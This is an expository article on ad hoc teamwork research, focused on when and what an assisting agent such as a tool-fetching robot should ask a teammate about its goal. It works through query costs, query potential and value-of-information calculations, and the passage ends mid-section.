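# Asking teammates about their goals in ad hoc teams: when to ask and what to ask

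## Helping a teammate whose goal is unknown

Ad hoc teamwork is cooperation with teammates whom an agent has not met and with whom it agreed nothing in advance. *A Penny for Your Thoughts* (Mirsky, Macke and colleagues, 2020) uses a common example, a hospital robot that fetches tools for a physician, to motivate its work on asking questions. The robot knows the building and the tools but not which room the physician is heading for, so it does not know which tool to bring. It can watch where the physician walks, which disturbs nobody, but it may have to wait at the tool cupboard until the destination becomes clear. It can also ask, which gets an answer at once but interrupts the physician, who would normally rather not be interrupted. An occasional question is acceptable if it makes the robot a better helper.

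Research on querying in ad hoc teams studies when such a question is worth asking and which question to ask. The researchers design only one agent, the *learner* (also called the ego agent or the ad hoc agent). The physician is its *teammate*, and a *query* is a question from the learner about the teammate's goal or plan.

### What the learner can take for granted

*Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, 2010) challenges researchers to build a single agent that collaborates well with teammates it has never met, on tasks to which every member can contribute. In its opening example, a cyclist falls badly in a park in a foreign country, and several strangers run to help. Somebody should call an ambulance and somebody should check the victim's breathing, but the helpers don't know who has a phone or first aid training, and some of them share no language. They all want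 the same thing but have had no chance to organise. Rescue robots from different countries may face the same problem at an earthquake site, as may a new program that has to work with old ones that nobody can alter any more.

Stone and colleagues also proposed a test that starts with a team that can already do the task. The evaluator replaces a random member with the learner and scores the team, then repeats this with other tasks and teams. A learner does well only if it fits into whatever team it joins.

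*A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) defines the setting by three assumptions. First, there is no prior coordination, so the team cannot assign roles or train together beforehand. The learner may still have general knowledge, for example that a fast soccer player probably makes a good striker. Second, the learner has no control over its teammates and cannot change their policies (their rules for choosing actions) or their communication protocol. Teammates may well react to what the learner does, but they do so according to their own policies. Third, the teammates mean to cooperate. They share an objective with the learner, and any private objectives they have do not conflict with the shared one.

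These three assumptions have stayed stable. *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Zorzi, Castellini and colleagues, 2025) applies them to warehouse robots, where a designer may control one robot while proprietary software runs the rest. In that setting, the learner has to find out how another robot drives, because it can hurry past a cautious robot but should slow down near a reckless one.

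The assumption of cooperation is the most open to doubt. Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas (2026), in *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals*, point out that sharing a journey with a friend makes sense if you have the same destination, but not if the friend is going the other way. They built tasks in which the learner's and teammate's goals overlap fully, partly or not at all, so the learner must also decide whether to collaborate. One result relevant to asking is that adding a component that learned to predict the teammate's actions helped more when the learner could see less about the teammate's goals. Researchers who study queries mostly don't consider whether goals overlap, which seems reasonable in the hospital example because the physician does want the tool.

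### Inferring a goal by watching

A learner that only watches its teammate needs a list of candidate goals and a *belief*, which assigns a probability to each goal. It revises the belief by Bayes' rule after each of the teammate's actions. It multiplies the old probability of each goal by the probability that a teammate with that goal would have taken the action, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The survey by Mirsky and colleagues describes this as the dominant way to identify a teammate. Most of the work it covers applies the rule to "types" of teammate, where each type is a complete way of acting. When the learner needs to know the teammate's destination, the type is the goal.

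Suppose the physician is walking across a floor laid out as a grid, towards one of three rooms. Room A is four squares east and one north, room B is four east and three south, and room C is three west. The robot has no reason to favour any of them, so each starts at 1/3. The physician steps east. To use this, the robot needs a model of how people walk, and Macke, Mirsky and Stone (2021), in *Expected Value of Communication for Planning in Ad Hoc Teamworks*, supply a convenient one: the teammate picks evenly among all the shortest routes to its goal. Room A has 5 shortest routes, of which 4 begin with a step east. Room B has 35, of which 20 begin that way, a share of 4/7. No shortest route to C begins with a step east. The new belief in room A is therefore

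(1/3 × 4/5) / (1/3 × 4/5 + 1/3 × 4/7 + 1/3 × 0) = 7/12, or about 0.58.

Room B gets 5/12, about 0.42, and room C is ruled out after one step. Telling A from B can take much longer. If the physician keeps walking east, the belief in A rises to 0.68, then 0.78, then 0.88, and only the fifth step, north or south, reveals which room it is. A physician bound for B might also have gone south at the start, which would have revealed the goal immediately, so how long watching takes depends partly on luck.

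The update depends on how accurate the model of the teammate is. If a physician on the way to A first goes west for a coffee, the belief in A falls to zero, and later evidence can't raise it because the rule multiplies the previous belief. The survey reports a related problem with teammates who change their behaviour partway through. One fix it reports is to let the belief drift back towards its starting values over time.

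*RecBayes* (Ribeiro, Oren and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method for identifying both the team and its task from the learner's own partial view. The method doesn't need the full state of the environment or the teammates' actions, even in training. The learner first works with each of a set of known teams on known tasks and records its own actions and observations. These records are used to train a recurrent neural network (one that keeps a memory of the sequence so far) to identify the combination of team and task. In a new episode, the network gives a probability for each combination after every observation. The learner has a ready-made policy for each combination and mixes these policies according to the probabilities.

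Ribeiro and colleagues tested RecBayes on two grid games, one about collecting food and one about catching prey. The games had up to 970,200 states, and the agent saw a five-by-five area of squares. The researchers scored each agent on a scale where 0 is the performance of a learner acting at random and 1 is that of the team member the agent replaced. One version of RecBayes scored at least 0.90 in 10 of 12 settings and the other in 11. In the end, the network correctly identified every team and task.

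The scoring scale makes RecBayes look better than it is, though, because random behaviour does so badly. In the larger prey-catching game, with the team known and the task unknown, the better version scored 0.89 but needed 59 steps on average, against 12 for the original team member and 16 for a learner of the same kind that knew the task from the start. The results vary a great deal from run to run, but the gap of about 43 steps fairly illustrates how much longer a game can take when the learner has to work out the task by watching. When only the team was unknown, the same version did no worse than its informed counterpart. The delay came from not knowing the task, which a single question might have cleared up. RecBayes also deals only with teams and tasks it has met before.

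### When the teammates share a language

Most early research on ad hoc teamwork gave the learner no way to ask teammates about their goals. Mirsky and colleagues call this a reasonable default because different people build the agents at different times, so there is no reason to expect a common protocol. But the original challenge from Stone and colleagues allowed for communication. They wanted a learner that could cope with teammates whether or not it could talk to them. Agents built separately may still happen to share a language, and language models make this much more likely. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) describes a benchmark in which such models have to work together in ordinary, unstructured language, with no shared training and no protocol agreed beforehand.

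A shared language gives the learner a second source of evidence, which it can use whenever it chooses. The other assumptions still hold, so the teammate's policy determines how the teammate responds when the learner speaks.

Barrett, Agmon and colleagues (2014), in *Communicating with Unknown Teammates*, were the first to study a learner that reasons about what to say to an unfamiliar team. They used a multi-armed bandit, a standard problem named after slot machines, in which an agent repeatedly chooses one of several arms and each arm pays out with its own fixed probability. Their illustration is a group of robots carrying supplies after a disaster, where each arm is a route. Every round had two phases. First, all agents could broadcast messages, at a price; then each of them pulled an arm. The team's score was the sum of the payoffs minus the cost of the messages. An agent could send three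 kinds of message:

- the arm it had pulled last and what that arm paid;
- its average payoff from a given arm, with the number of pulls behind that average;
- a suggestion that the others pull a given arm.

None of these is a question. In most of the experiments, the learner already knew how good the arms were and had to move a team whose habits it did not know towards the best arm.

Barrett and colleagues proved that a learner who knows its teammates' policies and the arms can compute its best behaviour in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows as a fixed power of the number of rounds and teammates. They extended the result to teammates drawn from a continuous range of policies and to arms the learner does not know, though in these cases the computed behaviour is only near-optimal. Even with two arms, seven teammates and ten rounds, their bound on the number of states is about 1.4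 × 10^17. For the experiments, they switched to an approximate planner that samples possible futures.

That planner beat both a learner that never sent messages and one that always sent its last observation. Its advantage shrank as the penalty for sending messages rose, and it sent none when the penalty was too high. A more informative test used teams that students had written for a course, without ad hoc teamwork in mind. Communication initially made little difference with these teammates because the teams quickly found the best arm by themselves. It was worth the penalty only when the researchers misled the team by making the best arm give the teammates low rewards during the first five rounds.

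The bandit problem leaves out most of what makes the hospital example hard. Everyone in the bandit problem wants the same payoffs, so there is no hidden goal to ask about. Each task is also a single choice, so the learner can't watch a plan unfold and never has to decide whether to ask now or wait to see whether the teammate's later actions give a clue.

### One designer or many

Planning research already had a theory of communication in which messages carry a penalty. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2004) used a model called Dec-POMDP-Com. In a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP), several agents share one reward, and each acts on its own incomplete view of the world. Dec-POMDP-Com adds messages that carry a penalty. A solution is a joint policy, which tells every agent how to act and when to communicate. *A Semi-Decentralized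 Approach to Multiagent Control* (2026) describes the model as letting the designer centralise the agents at will, provided the team accepts the penalty for the messages.

In the hospital, such a designer would also program the physician. The physician could announce every destination on leaving a room, or the two agents could agree beforehand that a raised hand means room B. Macke and colleagues note that in both settings everyone cooperates and the communication protocol is fixed in advance. However, a Dec-POMDP-Com is a single model covering all the agents' plans, while in ad hoc teamwork one agent plans with limited knowledge of what the others will do.

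That makes the computation easier in one respect. *Efficient Multiagent Planning via Shared Action Suggestions* (2024) notes that solving a Dec-POMDP-Com over a fixed number of steps is NEXP-complete, so no polynomial-time method can do it. If the teammates' policies are fixed, the learner can treat them as part of the environment and plan only for itself, which is how Barrett and colleagues got their polynomial results. But the learner then has to find out what a central designer would already know. Training all the agents together doesn't solve this problem either. According to the survey by Mirsky and colleagues, agents that learn as a team often achieve good results by sacrificing performance with teammates they have not seen before.

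### The tool fetching domain

To study hidden goals and queries together, Mirsky and colleagues turned the hospital scene into a small grid world called the tool fetching domain. The teammate, called the *worker*, walks to one of several workstations and knows from the start which one. Each workstation needs its own tool, and the tools lie in a toolbox elsewhere on the grid. The learner, called the *fetcher*, is the other agent and the only one that can pick tools up. It has to bring the right tool to the worker's workstation in as few steps as possible, without knowing at first which workstation that is.

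Both agents act once per time step. They can move one square or stay put, and the fetcher can also pick up a tool or ask a question, such as whether the worker's goal is one of a named set of workstations. The worker always answers at once and truthfully, but answering takes up its turn, so both agents lose a step of movement when the fetcher asks a question. The fetcher can carry only one tool, and if it picks up another, it drops the first on the square where it is standing. The episode ends when both agents have reached the worker's goal workstation and the fetcher is holding the right tool for it.

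*Query Content in Sequential One-shot Multi-Agent Limited Inquiries* (Macke, Mirsky and Stone, 2020) later spread the tools over several toolboxes, but the difficulty is easiest to see with one toolbox. The fetcher has to go there whatever the worker's goal is, so not knowing the goal doesn't slow it down on the way. The worker is walking too, and each step it takes may rule out a workstation without the fetcher having to ask. At the toolbox, the fetcher has to choose a tool. If two workstations are still possible, it can guess and risk having to come back, wait until the worker's movement reveals its goal, or use a step to ask a question.

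## Setting up the problem: goals, permitted questions and their price

At the toolbox, the fetcher can guess, wait or ask. To compare these options, it needs the designer to supply a definition of a goal, a list of the questions it may ask and a price for each one. Mirsky and colleagues supplied all three in a model called SOMALI CAT (Sequential One-shot Multi-Agent Limited Inquiry, Communication in Ad hoc Teamwork). Macke and colleagues formalized the model in 2021 and tried other prices.

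### The model and its assumptions

In the formal version, a problem has five parts, written (S, A_A, A_T, T, C).

- S is the set of states. In the tool fetching domain, a state records where both agents are, where the tools lie and which tool the fetcher holds.
- A_A is the set of the learner's actions. Some of these change the world, such as moving or picking up a tool, and Macke and colleagues call them *ontic* actions. The others are queries.
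- A_T is the set of the teammate's actions, which are either ontic actions or responses to queries.
- T is the transition function. It gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and what both agents do.
- C is the joint cost, a single number for each pair of actions. Any pair of ontic actions costs 1.

A goal is a set of states that share some desired property. For example, the goal "station 2" contains every state in which both agents are at station 2 and the fetcher holds the tool for that station. The state does not include the worker's goal, so the learner can see the whole state and still not know what to fetch.

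A question takes up both agents' turns, so it changes only what the learner knows and always delays the whole team by one joint action. This makes questions simple to account for. If only the fetcher lost a step, a question would cause no delay whenever the fetcher was going to arrive early and wait for the worker anyway. When the fetcher waits instead of asking, the worker keeps walking.

The model also assumes that the task is sequential, so it takes a series of actions, unlike the single choice in the bandit problem of Barrett and colleagues. The task is also one-shot, so the learner has no record of the worker's earlier habits and can't use the worker's answers in a later episode. The environment is static (nothing changes unless an agent changes it), deterministic (each action always has the same effect, so every probability in T is 0 or 1) and fully observable (the learner sees everything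 the worker does).

The teammate knows the environment perfectly and plans optimally, but it takes no account of the learner's plans or costs. In the grid world, the worker takes a shortest route to its station and does not choose a route to help the fetcher guess which station that is. This lack of help seems realistic, since *Exploring the Cost of Interruptions in Human-Robot Teaming* (Mannem, Macke and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier research in which people working in a team did not think about making their destination clear through the way they walked.

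Optimal planning also makes it easy to rule goals out. In the experiments by Macke and colleagues, when the worker takes a step that isn't on any shortest route to a goal, the fetcher sets that goal's probability to zero and rescales the rest. This is cruder than a full Bayesian update. When the physician in the earlier example took one step east, the full update gave rooms A and B probabilities of 7/12 and 5/12. The simpler rule gives each 1/2 because it only eliminates room C.

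Finally, there is one communication channel, on which only the learner can start an exchange. The teammate answers promptly and truthfully, and its answers arrive without noise. Together, these assumptions make the teammate's goal the only thing that matters that the learner doesn't know, and give the learner a reliable way to find it out. Real teammates violate several of these assumptions.

### Asking about a set of goals

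The standard query in this model is "Is your goal in G′?", where G′ is a subset of the possible goals. The worker answers yes or no, and the learner discards the goals outside G′ after a yes or the goals inside it after a no.

Mirsky and colleagues chose this form because it can replace any question that separates some goals from others, as long as the learner knows which goals fit which answer. "Is your goal on the right?" becomes a question about the set of stations on the right. "What are your next *k* actions?" takes more work to convert, because the learner has to match each possible reply to the goals it fits. In the example of the physician's three rooms, with *k* = 1, the reply "west" means room C, "north" means A, "south" means B, and "east" leaves both A and B possible.

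Replacing one type of question with another sometimes takes more than one question. A yes-or-no question can only split the goals into two groups, so a learner may need two of them to tell three rooms apart, where one open question would do. The answer to a question about the next action, unlike the answer to one about the goal, also depends on which route the physician has picked.

Asking whether a teammate's goal is in a set gives the same information as asking whether it is outside that set, so *n* goals allow 2^(*n*−1) − 1 different yes-or-no questions that can tell the learner something. There are three such questions for three stations, but about 5.6 × 10^14 for the 50 stations that Macke and colleagues used, far too many for the fetcher to check one by one.

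### Why the permitted questions matter

This list leaves out an obvious question, "What is your goal?" Mirsky and colleagues defined it as a possible query and used it in small examples, but left it out of their main comparison of algorithms. That comparison covered 100 random layouts, each with 400 stations on a 50 × 50 grid.

Mirsky and colleagues judge an algorithm by its *marginal cost*, meaning how much more an episode cost than it would have if the learner had known the goal from the start. If the fetcher may spend one step asking "What is your goal?", it can walk to the toolbox, ask, pick up the right tool and leave. Whatever the layout, it arrives one step later than a fetcher that knew the goal from the start. They dropped the question because the marginal cost would always equal the one step spent asking, leaving nothing to compare.

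In the main comparison, each query instead named half of the goals that were still possible. Finding the right one among 400 stations can take nine such questions. The worker's steps rule out many stations in the meantime, but the last few were hard to rule out because the stations stood in two-by-two blocks. Telling the four stations in a block apart takes two questions if the worker's movements don't help. The fetcher therefore has to decide when asking is worthwhile, because each question uses up a step and rules out only half of the remaining goals.

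The problem of what to ask arises from the designer's restriction on which questions are permitted. A hospital robot that shares a language with the physician could ask where the physician is going, and it should if that question has no higher price than any other. The restriction makes more sense when the teammate can only nod or press a button, or when an open question is harder to answer. *The Collaboration Gap* describes the protocols in earlier ad hoc teamwork as highly restrictive, partly because agents that could handle free language did not exist yet. Now that they do, a designer who limits the questions needs a reason, and the best one is usually that some questions have a higher price than others.

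### One step, or a charge for each goal

Under the simplest rule, each query takes one step, whatever it contains. The tool fetching domain originally used this rule. It is easy to interpret because the cost of an episode is its length, but a question about 200 stations takes no more steps than a question about one.

In a 2020 workshop paper, Macke and colleagues introduced a price that depends on content. Each query has a base cost, and each station it names adds a fixed charge:

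price = base cost + (cost per station × number of stations named).

If a question has a base cost of 0.5 plus 0.1 for each station it names, "Is your goal station 1, 3 or 5?" costs 0.5 + 3 × 0.1 = 0.8. This replaces the usual cost of 1 for a joint action. A question therefore costs less than a step of walking if it names fewer than five stations, the same if it names five, and more if it names more than five.

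Under this rule, two questions that give the same information can have different prices. If stations 1, 2 and 3 are all possible, asking about station 1 gives the fetcher the same information as asking about stations 2 and 3, but the first question costs 0.6 steps and the second 0.7. The difference grows with the number of stations. With 50 possible stations, a question about half of them costs 3 steps if each station adds 0.1 and 13 steps if each adds 0.5. At 0.5 per station, a question about a single station costs 1 step, as it did under the original rule.

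When Macke and colleagues raised the charge from 0 to 0.5 per station in their 2021 experiments, their planner asked 23% fewer questions in total. Of the three simpler rules for asking, only the one that took the charge into account still beat a fetcher that never asked when all stations were equally likely and the charge was high enough.

Designers still need to restrict the questions under this pricing. "What is your goal?" names no stations, so it would cost just 0.5 under the formula and be a better choice than any other question that could identify the goal. Macke and colleagues avoid this by allowing only questions about sets. A designer who wants to permit the open question has to price it separately, because the formula gives no basis for choosing that price.

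### What a question costs a person

Mannem and colleagues tried to measure the price of questions directly. They built the tool fetching domain in a room, with a grid of one-metre squares, and had 30 people play the worker. Each participant walked to one of four stations while trying to remember ten words, and a robot fetched a pen of the right colour. An operator secretly controlled the robot, which asked one of three kinds of question on the way. Three shapes identified each station, so the robot could name a station in full ("Are you going to the cross-triangle-pentagon station?"), ask about a single shape, or ask "What station are you going to?"

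A metronome set the pace at one step every five seconds, and a question and its answer took about as long. The original penalty of one step per question was therefore about right as a measure of time. The questions hardly affected the memory task. Only one of 27 comparisons with the round in which the robot asked nothing showed a significant difference. When the robot asked from five metres away, the share of written words that were correct fell from 97.9% to 95.7%.

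The participants' opinions changed more. They rated the robot as less helpful whenever it asked anything, although the differences were often smaller than one point on a five-point scale. Among the three kinds of question, only the open one was significantly more distracting than no question. Answering it meant reciting three shapes while remembering ten words. This is some reason to penalize "What is your goal?" more than a yes-or-no question, but it is weak evidence for any particular penalty. The participants were all aged 18 to 22, and everyone did the round without questions first, when they may have been more alert.

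The experiment also suggests that pricing a question by the number of stations it covers doesn't suit people well. "Are you going to a station with a cross?" may cover several stations, but it is shorter than the full name of one. The price can instead depend on the number of words, or fall over time as the person becomes easier to interrupt.

A penalty measured in steps combines several burdens that a designer may want to keep separate. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) separates them for software agents that work in parallel for one person, such as a procurement manager whose agents each handle a purchase. It assigns one penalty to sending a question, for the interruption, another to answering it, for the person's time, and a third to each period in which the task remains unfinished, for the delay. The person is available in each period only with a certain probability,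 so answers may not come immediately, but the agent can work on other parts of its task while it waits.

Suppose the interruption costs 0.5, the answer costs 1, each period of delay costs 1, and the person is available in a quarter of the periods. An agent with nothing else to do waits four periods on average, so its question costs 0.5 + 1 + 4 = 5.5. An agent with four periods of other work loses only about 1.27 periods on average, because the answer often arrives before the agent finishes that work, so the same question costs about 2.77. In this case the cost depends on the agent's situation as well as on the question, which neither of the grid-world rules allows for.

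### How much asking could save

Once the goals, questions and prices are in place, the designer can check whether asking is ever worthwhile. Mirsky and colleagues define the *query potential* of a domain D as the largest share of an episode's cost that asking could save:

P(D) = max over *p* of [C₀(*p*) − min over *k* ≥ 1 of C_k(*p*)] / C₀(*p*).

Here *p* is a plan the teammate might follow. C₀(*p*) is the cost of the episode if the learner acts as well as it can without asking any questions, and C_k(*p*) is the cost if it asks exactly *k*. Because *k* must be at least 1, the formula compares never asking with asking at least once, and the result can be negative.

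For a positive case, imagine a physician walking down a corridor with three rooms at the far end, one on the left, one on the right and one straight ahead. The first nine steps are the same for all three rooms, and the tenth shows which one it is. The robot needs five steps to reach the toolbox and can pick up a tool on the sixth. Each room is eight steps from the toolbox. (The timing follows an example in slides by Mirsky and colleagues, where two stations can look the same for nine steps and the fetcher must commit at the sixth.)

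A robot that knew the room would pick up the tool on step 6 and arrive on step 14. Without asking, it stands at the toolbox until the physician's tenth step, picks up the tool on step 11 and arrives on step 19. If it can ask "What is your goal?" for one step, it asks on step 6, picks up the tool on step 7 and arrives on step 15. The query potential is

(19 − 15) / 19 = 4/19, or about 0.21.

The robot could do slightly better than just waiting by holding a random tool in the meantime, which saves a step if the guess is right. This doesn't change the result, because the formula uses the plan for which asking saves the most, and the guess is wrong for that plan.

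Now suppose two rooms are at opposite ends of the corridor and the physician starts in the middle, while the robot's distances stay the same. The physician's first step reveals which room they are heading for, long before the robot reaches the toolbox. The robot arrives on step 14 if it asks nothing and on step 15 if it asks one question, and more questions delay it further. The potential is (14 − 15) / 14, or about −0.07, so a robot in this building should never ask.

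The price of a question can also change the sign of the potential. In the building with three rooms at the far end, an answer saves the robot five steps before subtracting the price. The potential would be zero at a price of 5 steps and slightly negative at 5.5.

A negative potential rules out asking, but a positive one means only that asking would be worthwhile for at least one of the teammate's possible plans. Suppose the building has a fourth room in the opposite direction from the three at the far end, also eight steps from the toolbox, and the physician goes there in 99 out of 100 episodes. The potential is still 0.21. Over those 100 episodes, a robot that always asked at the start would save four steps in one episode and waste one step in each of the other 99.

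## What an answer is worth

In the building with the fourth room, an answer saves the robot five steps, but only in one episode out of 100. On average it saves 0.05 steps, far less than the one step it takes to ask. This average is the *value of information*, the expected improvement in the outcome from having an answer before acting. It does not subtract the steps spent asking.

The calculation is much older than research on ad hoc teams. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a 1961 book by Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer and a 1966 paper by Ronald Howard, and uses it to decide when a software assistant should ask its user a question.

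### The calculation

Let b(g) be the probability that the learner assigns to goal g, and U(g, a) the utility of action a if the goal is g. In the examples below, utility is minus the number of steps lost. The learner calculates the value of a question as follows.

1. Find the best action now. Its expected utility is V(b) = max over *a* of Σ b(g) U(g, a), where the sum runs over the goals.
2. For each possible answer y, use Bayes' rule to work out b_y, the belief it would hold after hearing that answer.
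3. Find the best action under each of these new beliefs, which gives V(b_y).
4. Average these values, weighting each by the probability p(y) of the answer.
5. Subtract the value of acting now: VoI = Σ p(y) V(b_y) − V(b).
6. Subtract the price of the question to get its *net value*.

The learner asks the question with the highest net value if that value is above zero. Otherwise it acts.

Suppose the fetcher is standing at the toolbox and three workstations are still possible. Stations a and b, each with probability 0.4, need tool 1, and station c, with probability 0.2, needs tool 2. Picking up the wrong tool wastes 10 steps. If the fetcher acts now, it should take tool 1, which wastes 2 steps on average (0.2 × 10), compared with 8 for tool 2.

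If the fetcher asks "Is it c?", it takes tool 2 after a yes and tool 1 after a no. Both choices are right, so it loses no steps and the question is worth 2 steps. If asking takes one step, the net value is 1 step.

Asking "Is it a?", by contrast, is worth nothing, because the fetcher takes tool 1 whatever the worker replies. The worker says yes with probability 0.4, and tool 1 is then certain to be right. If the worker says no, the goal is b with probability 2/3 and c with probability 1/3, so tool 1 is still the better choice, with an expected loss of 3.33 steps. The average loss is 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 3.33 = 2 steps, the same as without asking.

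*Policy Communication for Coordination with Unknown Teammates* (Sarratt and Jhala, 2016) calculates the sum by comparing the learner's new plan with its old one after each possible answer. A yes to "Is it c?" makes the fetcher switch tools, which saves 10 steps. This happens a fifth of the time, so it saves 2 steps on average. All other answers leave the plan unchanged and add nothing. A no to "Is it a?" raises the expected loss from 2 to 3.33, but the fetcher was already in that position before it asked.

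The open question "What is your goal?" is also worth 2 steps, because the fetcher loses only 2 steps by not knowing the goal. No other question or series of questions about the goal can be worth more. If every question takes more than 2 steps to ask, the fetcher can pick up tool 1 without comparing questions.

### Value and information gain

Many methods for choosing questions measure something else, *information gain*, which is the expected fall in the entropy of the belief. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits:

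H(b) = −Σ b(g) log₂ b(g).

Entropy is 1 bit for two equally likely goals and 2 bits for four. The fetcher starts with 1.52 bits. A no to "Is it c?" has probability 0.8 and leaves a and b equally likely, which is 1 bit, so the expected information gain is 1.52 − 0.8 = 0.72 bits. A no to "Is it a?" has probability 0.6 and leaves 0.92 bits, so the expected gain is 0.97 bits. A fetcher that maximised information gain would therefore prefer "Is it a?" to "Is it c?", and would lose a step getting an answer it cannot use.

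| Question | Bits about the goal | Bits about the tool | Value in steps | Net value at a price of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it c? | 0.72 | 0.72 | 2 | 1 |
| Is it a? | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0 | −1 |
| What is your goal? | 1.52 | 0.72 | 2 | 1 |

One fix is to measure uncertainty about the tool instead of the goal. This puts "Is it c?" ahead, but "Is it a?" still gains 0.17 bits even though it saves no steps. Either answer changes how sure the fetcher is of tool 1, but the fetcher would choose tool 1 anyway.

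Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010) show in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* that choosing questions by information gain can work very badly when many goals call for the same action. In the tool fetching domain, suppose there are 50 equally likely stations, 49 of which need tool 1, and the fetcher can ask about only one station at a time. Every question gives the same number of bits about the goal, so the fetcher has no reason to start with the one station that needs a different tool. If it has to be certain of the tool before it moves, it may need about 25 questions on average, when asking about that station would have been enough. Choosing by value of information selects that question first. But if fetching a wrong tool wastes 10 steps, the question is worth only 10/50 = 0.2 steps, so a fetcher that can risk being wrong shouldn't use a step to ask it.

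Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, point out that information gain is the value of information for one particular task. Suppose the learner only has to state its belief, and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true goal. Its expected score is then −H(b), and an answer improves that score by exactly the information gain. Information gain is therefore the right measure for a learner that only has to know the goal, but a fetcher has a different task. In the paper's comparison of the two measures, which used assistants that answer ambiguous questions, the answers were about equally correct. With one of the language models, however, assistants using two rules based only on uncertainty asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions as those using value of information.

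How much this matters depends on how many goals share an action. If a, b and c each needed a different tool, "Is it a?" would be worth 4 steps and "Is it c?" only 2, and information gain would rank them in the same order. The original tool fetching domain also has a different tool for each station. When there are several toolboxes, the fetcher's next move is the same for all the stations whose tools are in the same box, so the measures can disagree again.

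### Why a free answer cannot hurt

The question "Is it a?" was worth nothing. Under the conditions set out below, no free question has negative value, and the proof uses two facts.

The first fact is that V is convex, meaning that its graph never rises above the line segment joining any two of its points. This is because the expected utility of any fixed action, Σ b(g) U(g, a), is linear in the belief, and V(b) is the highest of these linear functions. The second fact is that the beliefs after the possible answers average out to the present belief: Σ p(y) b_y = b. This is because p(y) b_y(g) is the probability that the goal is g and the answer is y, and adding this up over all the answers gives the probability of g.

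Jensen's inequality states that, for a convex function, the average of the values is at least as high as the value at the average. Therefore

Σ p(y) V(b_y) ≥ V(Σ p(y) b_y) = V(b),

and the value of information is never negative. In Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, the same comparison appears as the average of several maxima against the maximum of an average. A learner that hears the answer first can fit its action to each case, and one that acts now has to choose a single action for all of them.

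In the example, let p be the probability that the worker needs tool 2. The best expected utility is −10p when p is below 0.5 and −10(1 − p) when it is above, so its graph is a V with the bend at 0.5. The fetcher starts at p = 0.2. The answer to "Is it a?" moves p to 0 or 1/3. Both are on the same arm of the V, so the average expected utility after the answer is the same as before it. The answer to "Is it c?" moves p to 0 or 1, on opposite sides of the bend, so the average rises. *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton, 1991) applies the same reasoning to medical tests. A doctor should treat when the probability of disease is above some threshold, so a test is worthless if every result leaves the probability on the same side of that threshold.

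Philosophers usually credit the theorem to I. J. Good, who published a three-page note on it in 1967. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) describes earlier versions, including an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson. Good also showed that the gain is more than zero unless one action is best whatever the answer is.

### What the proof assumes

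The proof is about the utility the learner expects, so its guarantee holds only if the learner's model is correct. Suppose the worker mishears "Is it c?" and gives the wrong answer 30% of the time, but the fetcher believes every answer. The fetcher then picks the wrong tool 30% of the time and loses 3 steps on average, compared with 2 if it hadn't asked, even though the question itself took no steps.

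If the fetcher knew about the mishearing, the probability of c after a yes would be 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.24) = 0.37. That is still below one half, so it would take tool 1 whatever the answer and lose the same 2 steps as before. An answer that is wrong with probability *e* is worth 2 − 10*e* steps here, until its value reaches zero at *e* = 0.2. If asking takes one step, the question stops being worthwhile once one answer in ten is wrong.

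The same actions must also be available after the question, with the same results. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues limit their proof to questions that change only what the learner knows. The tool fetching domain satisfies this because a query leaves both agents and all the tools where they were. In a real hospital, somebody else might take the last tool while the robot is talking. In a subtler case from Schwarz, you want to read a crime novel for the suspense and somebody offers to tell you who the villain is. You could still read the book, but knowing the villain would spoil the suspense, so you are right to refuse even though the information is free.

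The theorem applies to a single decision-maker whose surroundings do not react to what it knows. If the worker changed its route because of the question, the fetcher could end up worse off for having asked. The theorem also requires precise probabilities. Eichberger and Pasichnichenko (2025) show that the value of information can be negative for someone who lacks precise probabilities and dislikes the ambiguity. Neither problem arises in the formal model of the tool fetching domain, because the worker ignores the fetcher's plans and the fetcher has precise probabilities.

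### When the question has a price

The guarantee no longer holds when asking takes time. If each question takes one step, "Is it a?" loses a step every time. "Is it c?" saves one step on average, but in four episodes out of five the answer is no and the fetcher has used a step to confirm that its first choice was right. If a wrong tool wasted 4 steps instead of 10, the information gain would still be 0.72 bits, but the answer would save only 0.8 steps on average, less than the step spent asking. The fetcher should then take tool 1 without asking and accept being wrong a fifth of the time.

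The learner should therefore be surer before it stops asking when a mistake would waste more steps. Suppose the fetcher has to choose between two tools and can ask one question, which takes one step and reveals the right tool. If fetching the wrong tool wastes 10 steps, asking is worthwhile when the probability that the worker needs tool 2 is between 0.1 and 0.9. If it wastes 100 steps, the range widens to between 0.01 and 0.99. A rule such as "ask until 90% sure" suits the first case, but in the second it would make the learner stop asking far too soon.

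In an experiment by Dong and colleagues, naming the right animal earned 1 point and naming the right medical diagnosis earned 10. Each question deducted the same number of points in both tasks, but their agent kept asking about the diagnosis for several rounds after a fixed confidence threshold would have stopped it. An agent that estimates the value of an answer badly can still score lower by asking than by not asking. When they raised the deduction to 0.2 points per question, their agent averaged −0.96, while one that never asked scored 0.

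Subtracting the steps spent asking from the steps the answer is expected to save also treats losing ten steps as exactly ten times as bad as losing one. That is reasonable for a grid world, where the aim is a low average. It is less so for a surgeon who can tolerate short delays but not a long one. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* distinguishes the rise in expected utility from the highest price one should pay for the answer, and advises against using the rise in expected utility to compare information when attitudes to risk matter.

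### Where looking one step ahead fails

Step 3 of the calculation assumes that the learner will act as soon as it has the answer. This is called *one-step lookahead* or myopic analysis. In practice, the learner repeats the calculation after each answer and may well ask again, which contradicts the assumption, as Heckerman and colleagues note.

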